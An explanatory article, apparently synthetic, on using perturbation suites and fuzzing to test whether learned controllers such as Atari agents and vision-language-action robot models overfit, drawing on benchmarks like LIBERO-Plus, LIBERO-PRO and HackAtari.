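# Fuzzing and Small-Perturbation Tests for Overfitting in Learned Controllers

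## What perturbation tests are and when a failure indicates overfitting

A learned controller (or policy) is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a system's observations into its next action. Such controllers play video games, steer simulated cars and move robot arms. Engineers train them on recorded demonstrations, or by trial and error with a reward, and then measure how often they succeed on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks.

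Perturbation tests check how much a controller's benchmark score depends on the exact conditions of the benchmark. A perturbation is a deliberate change to one part of a test that keeps the task achievable and its goal the same. For example, the tester might move the camera a few centimetres or start the robot arm in a different posture. Some testers use a perturbation suite, which is a fixed, published set of perturbed tests used for every controller. Others use fuzzing, which is automated testing that repeatedly mutates inputs, runs the system, and uses the results to choose what to mutate next.

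*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The tests were altered versions of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles bowls, mugs and drawers. Success fell from 95% to below 30% in some conditions, above all when the camera or the arm's starting posture changed. *LIBERO-Plus* attributes this to overfitting, meaning success that depends on incidental features of the training or benchmark conditions and disappears when they change. That may well be right, but success can fall for other reasons, and a tester can't identify the cause from the fall alone.

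### The closed loop

A controller acts in a closed loop. At each step it receives an observation and outputs an action, which changes the world and so affects the next observation. An image classifier handles each picture separately, so a wrong label on one has no effect on the next.

The standard mathematical description of such a loop is the Markov decision process, which Kang, You and colleagues (2026) write as $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$ in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. $R$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Training searches for the controller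 $\pi$ with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. A run is a sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, in which everything after $s_0$ depends partly on the controller's actions.

A small early error can grow over the course of a task. Suppose an arm reaches for a cup and stops two centimetres to the left of where it stopped in the demonstrations. The next camera image shows a gripper position that appears rarely or never in the training data, so the next action is less accurate, and the image after that is even further from the training data. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) describes this pattern in earlier evaluations of VLA models, where small action errors near the start accumulated into large deviations and failed tasks, particularly in long ones. A tester therefore has to run the whole task, because accuracy on single recorded frames can stay high even when the success rate falls sharply.

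### Oracles and valid inputs

Every test needs an oracle, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. Kang and colleagues used three simple ones. In MountainCar, a toy problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, a run fails if the car has not passed position 0.5 within 200 steps. In BipedalWalker, which simulates a two-legged robot on rough ground, a run fails if the robot falls within 300 steps. In the driving simulator CARLA, a run fails if the car collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps. These rules take little computation but leave gaps. For example, a robot that stood still would pass the BipedalWalker rule, taken literally.

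Oracles can also count runs as failures when they arguably should not. Robot benchmarks usually compare the final positions of objects and gripper with hand-set thresholds, and *SPECOLA* (2026) shows examples of such runs near a threshold. It proposes a graded score, positive for success and negative for failure, that lets a tester see how the success rate would change under a different threshold. This matters for perturbation tests because a change that makes the arm set a cup down one centimetre further out could turn many passes into failures with hardly any loss of skill. The Lamarr Institute's 2021 introduction, *Fuzzy testing for AI systems*, adds that generic oracles mostly catch program crashes and computational errors, and that detecting subtler problems usually requires knowledge of the application.

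A failure is also weak evidence of overfitting if no controller could have succeeded. A test input is valid if a competent controller could succeed on it. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) notes that testers generally assume the correct answer stays the same after a perturbation. For a controller, the matching assumption is that the task is still achievable, and testers need to check this.

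A list of 66 numbers defines each CARLA test, so checking every configuration by hand is impossible. Kang and colleagues gave each input to a second, independently trained controller and counted the first controller's failure only if the second succeeded. The second controllers, one for each environment, failed 0% of random tests in MountainCar and BipedalWalker and 2.5% in CARLA. The rule is conservative because it discards every input that defeats both controllers, including hard but fair ones.

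### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing comes from software security. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines it as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs that may be malformed. In robotics, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes exposing ordinary programming faults by feeding vehicle software malformed inputs, such as "not a number" values and timestamps that run backwards. A test for overfitting needs valid inputs, but it uses the same loop of generating inputs and running the system on them. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) gives a general version of this loop, which for a controller runs as follows.

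1. Choose a seed input, a starting test case, from a pool. In MountainCar this is a starting position for the car.
2. Mutate it, for example by shifting that position slightly.
3. Run the controller from the mutated start until the task ends or time runs out.
4. Apply the oracle and record the result.
5. Add the mutated input to the pool if the run was interesting, and otherwise discard it. Return to step 1 until the budget is spent.

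Fuzzers differ mainly in what counts as "interesting". The Lamarr Institute lists two common criteria: the system's output got worse, or the run raised coverage, which is meant to measure how much of the system's possible behaviour the tests have exercised. Researchers dispute whether popular coverage metrics actually measure this.

A test oracle can detect faults without a known correct output. *PHYFU* (2023) fuzzes physics simulators by adding a small change to a seed state and simulating forward from both versions. It reports a fault when two clearly different starting states lead to nearly identical final ones ($\|s_0^{seed} - s_0^{mut}\| > \epsilon_I$ while $\|s_T^{seed} - s_T^{mut}\| < \epsilon_F$, with both thresholds fixed in advance). Because simulators can have such faults, either the simulator or the controller can be at fault in a failed run.

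### Suites, random sampling, guided search and worst-case attacks

A fixed suite is the best choice for comparing controllers, because they are all tested on the same cases. LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 cases. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) crosses 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 perturbations, three severities and five random seeds, for a total of 13,200 perturbed runs per controller. However, a fixed suite can only reveal weaknesses its designers thought of, and developers can train on cases that resemble those in it.

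Random sampling draws test conditions from a stated range, so the share of failures estimates the failure rate over that range. Kang and colleagues drew 1,000 random configurations per controller and found failure rates of 1.1% in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA. Estimating much lower failure rates requires far more runs and confidence bounds on the estimate.

Guided fuzzing uses the same testing budget to search for failures, so its crash counts are not failure rates. On the same BipedalWalker controller, random testing produced a distinct crash in 1.81% of test cases, and a guided fuzzer that Kang and colleagues call QDFuzz did so in 5.56%. The second figure is higher because the guided search spent more of its time where the controller was weak.

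Gradient-based attacks go further and use the controller's internals. The attacker computes how a measure of error $L$ changes with each part of the input $x$ and pushes every part in the harmful direction by a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

*ARB4WM* (2026) measures performance at several values of the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ and summarises the results by the area under the curve. Worst-case searches can also target the controller's outputs. The method in *RobustVLA* (2025) searches for the action noise that does the most damage and trains the controller against it. Such an attack comes close to the worst case within a budget, but failing under it is weak evidence of overfitting, because a bumped camera or dim lamp would not produce such a pattern and a controller can be sensitive to it even after very varied training.

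### Where perturbations enter

Chen and colleagues sort perturbations by where they enter the control loop. The table does the same and adds the initial state and other agents. Perturbation sizes come from Chen and colleagues unless a row names another source.

| Where it enters | Example | Unit and range of size | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The arm starts in a different posture | Offset in joint position, 0.1 to 0.5 in the simulator's units, in Fei and colleagues | Objects, camera, physics, goal |
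| Camera or sensor | The camera shifts and turns | Metres and degrees: up to 0.01 m and 5° (mild), up to 0.05 m and 15° (strong) | True positions of robot and objects, goal |
| Instruction | Synonyms replace some of the words | Probability of replacement, 0.2 to 0.85 | Scene, meaning of the instruction, goal |
| The robot's report of its own position (proprioception) | Noise in the reported gripper pose | Standard deviation, from 0.01 m and 5° to 0.05 m and 15° | True gripper pose, camera images, goal |
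| Action channel | Commands take effect late | Control steps of delay, 1 to 5 | Starting scene, sensors, goal |
| Physics | Objects become heavier or more slippery | Factor on mass and friction, from 0.8–1.25 (mild) to 0.5–2.0 (strong) | Starting positions, appearance, goal |
| Scene or other agents | Extra objects on the table; other cars in new places | Number of objects, 1 to 5; for cars, change in starting position, as in the CARLA tests of Kang and colleagues | The controlled robot or car, its sensors, goal |

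These units have no common scale. Ten degrees of camera rotation doesn't equal any known number of control steps of delay, so a ranking of families by damage depends on the ranges that the testers picked. Even within one family, the size of a "small" change varies widely. The changes that Fei and colleagues describe as modest include moving the camera to twice its original distance and rotating it around the scene by 15° to 75°, whereas the strongest camera shift in LIBERO-MOR is 15°. In the LIBERO-Plus results reported in *RoboSeed* (2026), a controller named ABot-M0 completed 94.92% of the cases with changed lighting and only 65.67% of those with a changed camera, but the paper warns that the categories differ in difficulty, so the gap does not establish a cause.

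A test can also keep the goal the same but change the instruction so that it no longer specifies that goal. *Colosseum V2* (2026) tests four changes to the instruction: a paraphrase, an instruction from another task, random English words, and no instruction at all. Only the paraphrase still specifies the original task. The strongest "ambiguous instruction" setting of LIBERO-MOR removes each attribute or spatial relation from the instruction with probability 0.92 but leaves the success checker unchanged. If the scene has two bowls and the word "black" has been removed, a controller that picks the wrong bowl has made a reasonable guess.

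### Measuring the loss

The basic quantity is the success rate. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) averages first over the runs of each task and then over tasks, so that a task with many runs does not dominate:

$$SR = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{1}{N_t} \sum_{r=1}^{N_t} \mathbb{I}[\text{run } r \text{ of task } t \text{ succeeds}]$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tasks, $N_t$ the number of runs of task $t$, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Clean success, $SR_{clean}$, is this rate without the perturbation, and perturbed success, $SR_{pert}$, is the rate with it. Two comparisons follow:

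$$\text{drop} = SR_{clean} - SR_{pert} \qquad\qquad \text{relative robustness} = \frac{SR_{pert}}{SR_{clean}}$$

The drop is in percentage points. Chen and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their drops are negative. Relative robustness is the success rate under perturbation divided by the clean success rate, so it is undefined when the clean rate is zero.

Relative robustness and the drop in success rate can rank controllers differently. In LIBERO-MOR, the success rate of a VLA model called AVA-VLA fell from 95.00% to 49.67%, a drop of 45.33 points, while UniVLA's fell from 79.00% to 39.68%, a drop of 39.32 points. AVA-VLA had the larger drop but slightly higher relative robustness, at 52.29% against 50.23%, because UniVLA started from a lower success rate. Publishing the success rates before and after perturbation lets readers calculate either measure.

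Careful testers also pair their runs. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) runs each task's 20 starting episodes under 13 conditions, using the same random seed for the controller and checking that the state before the perturbation is identical. Without pairing, the perturbed set could happen to contain harder starting positions, and their effect would look like an effect of the perturbation.

### Four causes of a drop

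A controller is brittle if a small change greatly reduces its performance, whatever the cause. Overfitting is one cause, but the perturbed task may also be harder, the controller may lack information it needs, or it may react badly to noise of any kind.

A controller may fail a perturbation test because the task has become harder. An arm that starts further from the cup has more ways to fail, regardless of how it was trained. Test designers can also raise the difficulty by selecting harder cases. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate cases and removed those that most or all of their baseline controllers solved, to avoid near-perfect scores. Under changed starting postures, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained jointly on all four LIBERO task sets scored 30.6% in their first analysis and 21.7% on the final benchmark. The controller was the same, so the selection of cases probably accounts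 for much of that difference.

*Missing information.* When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black frame, success fell to nearly zero. This doesn't indicate overfitting, because the controllers had no visual information. When only the outside view was blacked out and the wrist camera still worked, three controllers had success rates of 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3%. If it is unclear whether a task requires the missing information, comparing several controllers can help. LIBERO-MOR's strongest missing-proprioception setting replaces the robot's readings of its own position with zeros. Three of the seven controllers kept between 0.5% and 7.0% of their unperturbed success rate, while the other four kept about as much as in the milder settings. The tasks therefore didn't require the position readings, and the three controllers failed because they relied on them. The zeros may have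 made this worse, since they are false readings rather than absent ones.

A controller can fail a perturbation test because it is sensitive to noise in general, even if it hasn't overfit. For example, a controller that corrects sharply for every apparent error in position will shake when its sensors are noisy, even if it trained in many different rooms. Koopman and Wagner list accidental correlations in the training data and sensitivity to noise as separate reasons why a learned system may be brittle. Ghamizi and colleagues make a related distinction for classifiers, using "generalization" for performance on data from a somewhat different source than the training data and "robustness" for how much small changes to the input alter behaviour.

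These explanations are hard to separate in tests with motion blur. In LIBERO-MOR, the VLA model $\pi_{0.5}$ kept 67.0% of its clean success under mild blur but only 0.5% under strong blur, while another model, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% at all three blur levels. TBD-VLA's result suggests that the blurred images still contained enough information for the tasks, but it doesn't show whether $\pi_{0.5}$ had overfitted to sharp images or handles degraded images badly in general.

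A failure is harder to interpret when all the controllers share it. All seven got steadily worse as the action delay grew, and at five steps they kept between 15.7% and 44.5% of their clean success. This may be because acting on stale information is difficult for any controller, or because all seven had been adapted to LIBERO and their training never included delays.

### Comparing with a reference controller

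One way to separate difficulty from the rest is to give the same perturbed tests to a reference controller that trained on varied conditions. The numbers in this example are invented. The tested controller has 95% clean success and 30% perturbed success. The reference controller goes from 93% to 85%. Then:

$$(95 - 30) - (93 - 85) = 65 - 8 = 57$$

Difficulty explains about 8 points of the tested controller's 65-point drop. The other 57 come from its training or design, so they may include the effects of noise sensitivity or a missing sensor as well as overfitting. The case for overfitting is much stronger if the two controllers have the same network and sensors and differ only in the variety of their training data.

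The subtraction assumes that both controllers are tested on the same runs with the same oracle, and that the added difficulty lowers both success rates by about the same number of points. The second assumption fails when their clean rates are far apart or a score is near 0% or 100%, but it makes little difference here. If the added difficulty instead removes the same fraction of successes from each, the tested controller should keep 85/93 of its 95% success rate, or about 87%, which still leaves 57 points unexplained. The reference must also be competent at the task without having been trained on these particular cases, or its 8-point loss will understate how hard they are for a controller that hasn't seen them. The four success rates are estimates, and with 200 independent runs for each, the 57-point difference has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

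Fei and colleagues ran a real comparison close to this one. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, extra objects, wording and image noise. Success under changed cameras was 92.8%, compared with 55.6% for the jointly trained version without the varied data. Both versions used the same network design, so at least 37 points of the original loss came from training, and most of that is overfitting in the sense defined above. The new training cameras were only about 5° from the test cameras, so the result shows that the tasks were achievable from those angles but is weaker evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar ones.

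Under changed starting postures, the same retraining raised success only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Fei and colleagues made the new data by replaying the actions of the original demonstrations, which works for a moved camera but not a moved arm. The data therefore contained no varied starting postures, so the small gain doesn't show that these cases are mostly too hard. A better check is ABot-M0, which, according to *RoboSeed*, completed 942 of the 1,550 changed-posture cases (60.77%) with no extra training on LIBERO-Plus. At least those 942 were valid inputs, so difficulty cannot account for most of the failures of a controller that solves about one case in five. Because ABot-M0 is a different model, the comparison doesn't show whether training or design made the difference.

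## Atari players under random starts, repeated actions and simplified games

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is a benchmark in which a controller plays games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The controller receives the screen image, chooses a joystick move and tries to raise the score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the console had no source of randomness and the original ALE added none. Each game always begins in the same state, and the same moves always produce the same result. A controller that has found a good sequence of moves can therefore repeat it and get the same score without using the screen image.

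A program called the Brute deliberately exploits determinism in games. It builds a tree of the sequences of moves and screens it has seen, and records the reward on each branch. In a deterministic game, one visit is enough to learn a branch's exact reward. The Brute follows the best path it has found and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. Its developers reported in 2015 that it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In a later comparison by Machado and colleagues, it scored 6,909 in Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN (Deep Q-Network), the first method to reach human-level scores on a large share of the games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it scored only 1.1 against DQN's 32.2.

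### Random starts and sticky actions

Researchers first tried to prevent replay by varying the start. The 2015 evaluation of DQN began each test run with a random number of idle moves, during which the joystick does nothing. This defeats a single fixed sequence because its moves come at the wrong moments. But the game is still deterministic after the start, and a limit of 30 idle moves allows at most 31 starts. A controller could store a good sequence for each one, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. The idle moves have no effect in Freeway.

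Another group, also in 2015, started its test runs from points in recorded human games. These starts cover a wider range of situations, so they can also expose a controller that can handle only the opening of a game. They are just as weak at detecting a controller that replays stored sequences, and scores from different starts are hard to compare. A controller can score up to 21 points in a full game of Pong, but it can't reach that total in a run that begins late in the game.

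Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions, which add randomness throughout the run. At each time step the game executes the controller's new choice $a$ with probability $1-\varsigma$, and otherwise repeats the action it executed before:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. A stored sequence that changes action 20 times would then keep its exact timing in only $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, of runs. A controller that uses the screen can correct for the delays, which are usually short. An old action lasts three or more extra steps only 1.6% of the time ($0.25^3$).

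With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN kept at least 89% of its score in all five games tested. Both methods learned with sticky actions, so the experiment shows which learning methods rely on determinism, but not how a controller trained without sticky actions would cope with them. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to testing that. A controller trained in deterministic games did significantly worse under several kinds of mild randomness. A version trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but was more robust.

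Sticky actions can also lower the score of a controller that has memorised nothing. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a software framework for training Atari controllers, reports that sticky actions usually reduced scores but left a method called Rainbow ahead of DQN. The controller in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still beat the human baseline with sticky actions, but its performance dropped somewhat. The paper suggests that much of the drop came from mislabelled training data, because the game sometimes executed a different action from the one the learner had recorded. A modest drop is therefore not good evidence that a controller is replaying memorised actions, although a collapse like the Brute's is.

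### Training levels and unseen levels

Sticky actions leave the layout of a game unchanged, so a controller that has memorised the layout can still do well. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues measured this kind of memorisation in grid mazes, where the controller collects objects with positive rewards and avoids those with negative ones. They trained controllers on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on new mazes of the same type. Training reward reached the maximum in every case. Reward on unseen mazes rose with the number of training mazes, and controllers trained on 10 mazes did badly in all three types of maze.

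A second experiment reversed the sign of each object's reward with probability 0.5 in each training maze, then kept the signs fixed for that maze. An object's appearance therefore did not indicate its value, and a controller could do well only by memorising individual mazes. With small training sets, controllers still came close to the maximum reward.

Zhang and colleagues found that random starts and sticky actions did not necessarily prevent or detect overfitting. A likely reason is that a controller can memorise the best move for every position in a maze. If a repeated action carries it one square too far, it makes the move it memorised for that square.

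Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used many more levels. In their game, CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited. They trained eight controllers on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on a new level in every run, about 2 million in total. Each controller trained for 256 million time steps, and they repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. The performance gap between training and unseen levels was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable with 16,000. Both sets of levels came from the same generator and were equally hard on average, so difficulty can't explain the gap.

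The number of training levels a controller needs depends heavily on the task. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), about 10 random starting states were enough for one simple control task. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) trained controllers on a single level of a game called Zelda, and they scored close to the maximum on that level but often worse than random play on new ones.

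Adding noise during training may still reduce overfitting to levels, even where noise tests fail to detect it. Cobbe and colleagues trained a controller on 500 levels while replacing some of its actions with random ones. This improved its performance on unseen levels more than standard remedies such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

New levels from the same generator also share its regularities. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, and later researchers found that controllers had learned to run to the end of the level rather than to the coin. New levels can't reveal this unless the coin moves, because a controller that runs to the end collects it anyway. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) use this example in *HackAtari* to argue that testers need to change the game itself.

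### How HackAtari changes a game

HackAtari is a set of modified Atari games. The original source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes values in a game's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, for example, setting ten memory cells to zero turns all the cars black. Other changes are more involved. Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle in two places, and changing one of them has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. In the "lazy enemy" version of Pong, while the ball is travelling towards the controller, HackAtari keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to where it last hit the ball.

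The 2024 release had 50 variations on 16 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, expanded the set to more than 200 and tested 32 of them, on 17 games. They compared six learning methods: DQN, three methods derived from it (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), and PPO and IMPALA, which adjust the policy directly. The controllers trained on the original games for 200 million frames, then played 30 runs of each version without further learning. These runs included sticky actions at 0.25 and up to 30 idle moves at the start, so high scores on the original games show that the controllers could handle both.

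Most of the variations make the game easier or leave its difficulty about the same, because if a game gets easier and the score falls, added difficulty can't be the cause.

### Scores on the simplified games

All six methods did worse against the lazy enemy in Pong. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15 and DQN's from 19 to −15, while random play scores about −21. Scores from this study are averages over the middle half of the runs, which reduces the influence of extreme results. One explanation is that the controllers relied on the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball in the normal game and so indicates the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues had earlier found that hiding the opponent also reduced scores, which supports this explanation.

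Some very small changes had large effects. In Space Invaders, moving the protective shields three pixels to the right reduced DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, while PPO's fell only from 1,406 to 1,158. In Breakout, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball were made red, but was 413 when the blocks were. Stopping all the cars in Freeway reduced DQN's score from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8. PPO scored 39 in a second stopped-car version, labelled "edge", so stationary cars alone were not enough to make it fail.

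Some controllers did score higher when the game was made easier. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stopped moving, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106.

To check that the variations were not harder for people, Blüml and colleagues recruited 160 participants online and kept the data from 128. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation for 15. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They doubled in Freeway with stopped cars, from 17.7 to 35.8. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze, from 997 to 674.

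The comparison favours the human players because they always played the variation last, after extra practice, and could learn from their mistakes during its 15 minutes, while the controllers could no longer learn. Blüml and colleagues also selected these 15 variations partly because most controllers did worse on them, so the results don't show how often simplifying a game causes a failure. Raw scores can also mislead. In the Asterix variation, human scores rose from 1,358 to 20,384, but scores from random play also rose, from 219 to about 2,060, so part of the human improvement probably came from the variation giving more points for the same play.

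### Is a simplified game easier to learn?

A game that is easier for a person may not be easier for a controller that learns only from rewards. Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO controllers on the variations, which makes it possible to check this. This is a reference-controller comparison in which only the version of the game used for training differs. Each controller trained for 10 million frames, and the scores are averages over three training runs.

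| Variation | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the variation | Trained and tested on the variation | Random play on the variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway, all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 0 |
| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 0 |
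| Frostbite, stationary ice blocks | 313 | 265 | 991 | 59.4 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 135 |
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 109 |

In seven of the nine cases, PPO trained on the variation scored at least 90% of what it had scored on the original game, so most of the loss in those games came from what the original controllers had learned. This is clearest in Pong, where the goal stayed the same and a controller trained on the variation scored slightly higher than PPO had on the original game. The original controller's behavior fits the definition of overfitting because its success depended on how the opponent moved, which is incidental to returning the ball, and disappeared when that movement changed.

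The same result can also be described as a lack of transfer, since PPO had never trained against a motionless opponent. The two descriptions are compatible in Pong, where the controller failed to transfer because it relied on the opponent. The failure in Ms. Pac-Man is closer to those in the single-level experiments, because a controller trained in one maze has had little chance to learn navigation in general.

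In Kangaroo, the player guides a mother kangaroo up to her joey and earns points for reaching it, collecting fruit and punching monkeys. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and coconuts, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0, while the average human score rose from 460 to 2,431. But the PPO controllers that Delfosse and colleagues trained on this version also scored 0, as did random play. With no monkeys to punch, random moves may never reach a reward for the controller to learn from.

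The simplified Kangaroo is therefore easier to complete but apparently harder to learn, at least for PPO within 10 million frames. Removing the monkeys also removed points that the original controller could earn by fighting. The controller's score of 0 shows that it had not learned to climb to the joey, rather than that it had this skill and lost it when an incidental feature changed. Donkey Kong without barrels has the same pattern of scores, so both results are weak evidence of overfitting.

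Colour changes need a separate check because the PPO controllers of Blüml and colleagues received grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, in which two colours that look different to a person can become nearly the same shade. The red ball in Breakout may have been harder for the network to detect. Training PPO on the recoloured game would help to settle this. In Freeway, the table shows that PPO learned the version with identically coloured cars as well as the original, so lost visibility is unlikely to explain the drop in its score from 31.4 to 24.6.

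### Controllers that lost less

IMPALA's average score across the variations stayed above that of expert human players, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Against the lazy enemy in Pong, its score fell only from 9 to 6. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training method explains its performance. Its network may also matter, since Cobbe and colleagues found that the IMPALA network did better than an older one on unseen CoinRun levels, whatever the size of the training set. The HackAtari results can't separate these explanations, because the main text of the 2025 paper gives PPO the older network but the appendix gives it an IMPALA-style one.

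Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO controllers whose images contained only the game's objects, with the background masked out. When the player's boxer turned red in Boxing, the score of one of these controllers fell from 94 to 80, while ordinary PPO's fell from 99 to −1. Masking also led to a smaller drop against the lazy enemy in Pong, where the score fell from 18 to 12. However, when the two boxers swapped starting positions, the masked controller's score fell from 94 to −53, while ordinary PPO scored 57. Masking the background seems to have removed some of the controller's dependencies but made others worse.

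SCoBots, controllers that choose moves with decision trees based on the objects in the game, had the smallest overall loss, at 20%. Blüml and colleagues warn that future controllers may overfit to HackAtari's variations as the benchmark becomes popular.

### Pixel attacks

Huang and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient-based attacks could also greatly reduce the scores of trained Atari controllers, using pixel changes too small for a person to notice. As with other worst-case attacks, this is evidence of sensitivity rather than memorisation. Resistance to the attacks doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a controller that replays a fixed sequence of moves ignores the screen and is unaffected by changes to the pixels.

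## Robot arms that repeated memorised movements

The Atari controllers learned by trial and error, but most VLA models learn by imitation. People steer a robot arm through a task many times, and the network learns to output the action the person chose at each moment. If the task involves picking up a cup, the network may learn to find the cup and reach for it, or it may learn only to repeat the movement from the demonstrations. The repeated movement works just as well only while the cup stays in the same place.

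Two perturbation suites from October 2025, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, tested which of these the controllers had learned. Both alter the tasks of LIBERO, a benchmark on which many VLA models had success rates above 90%.

### VLA models and the LIBERO benchmark

A VLA model usually starts as a network that already handles images and text. In OpenVLA, an image encoder turns the camera picture into lists of numbers and passes them to a language model with 7 billion parameters, which also receives the instruction. Each robot action is a set of seven numbers that specify how the gripper moves and rotates and whether it opens or closes. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 steps and assigns each step a token, one of the units from which a language model builds text, so the model can produce an action the same way it produces a sentence. According to Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA's developers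 trained it on more than 970,000 recorded runs from different robots before fine-tuning it.

OpenVLA-OFT outputs actions directly as numbers and predicts several at once. $\pi_0$ adds a smaller network, called the action expert, that generates continuous movements. $\pi_{0.5}$ is a later, stronger model from the same family, trained on more varied data.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced the benchmark in *LIBERO* to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should not forget the earlier ones. They created 130 simulated tasks and recorded 50 demonstrations of each, with people steering the arm through a hand-held controller. The oracle is a list of conditions, such as "the bowl is on the plate", and a run succeeds when all of them are true. VLA developers mostly use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten:

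- **Spatial:** The robot puts a bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies the right one by its location.
- **Object:** The robot puts an item in a basket, and the item is different in each task.
- **Goal:** All ten tasks have the same objects in the same arrangement, and only the goal differs.
- **Long:** The tasks have several steps, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door. This suite is also called LIBERO-10.

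The controller is tested on the same tasks it was trained on. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects, surroundings and success rule all stay the same. Only the objects' starting positions vary, by amounts too small to see. This suited the original purpose of studying forgetting, which requires retesting the robot on tasks it has already learned. But the results are weak evidence of whether a controller can handle a different arrangement of the same objects.

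### LIBERO-PRO: moved, replaced and missing objects

LIBERO-PRO can change an object's colour, texture or size, move the objects, reword the instruction, replace the surroundings, or set a new goal. Each changed part of a task, $x^{(k)}$, has to stay within a set distance of the original part $x$:

$$\mathrm{dist}_k(x, x^{(k)}) \le \delta_k$$

Each kind of change $k$ has its own limit $\delta_k$. The limit bounds the change but does not ensure that it is small, so the results depend on the limits chosen.

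Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ with 50 runs per task, or 500 per suite for each kind of change. The controller they call OpenVLA is probably OpenVLA-OFT, because the guide to their code, *LIBERO-Pro* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), uses the OpenVLA-OFT software to run it. It also succeeded in 93% to 99% of runs on the unchanged tasks, close to the 97.1% that Fei and colleagues measured for OpenVLA-OFT and far above the 76.5% they measured for the original OpenVLA.

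The abstract reports that performance collapsed to "0.0%". In the position test, this is true of OpenVLA, which failed every run, and nearly true of $\pi_0$, which completed 10% of runs on two tasks and none on the other 38. But $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 38% of runs in the Goal suite, 20% in Spatial, 17% in Object and 8% in Long.

$\pi_{0.5}$'s success varied widely between the rearranged tasks, so these averages don't describe how it did on a typical one. The project's website, *LIBERO PRO Webpage* (2025), lists the results for each task. In the Goal suite, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed between 88% and 98% of runs on four tasks and none on the other six. Across all four suites, it completed more than half the runs on nine tasks and at most 20% on the remaining 31.

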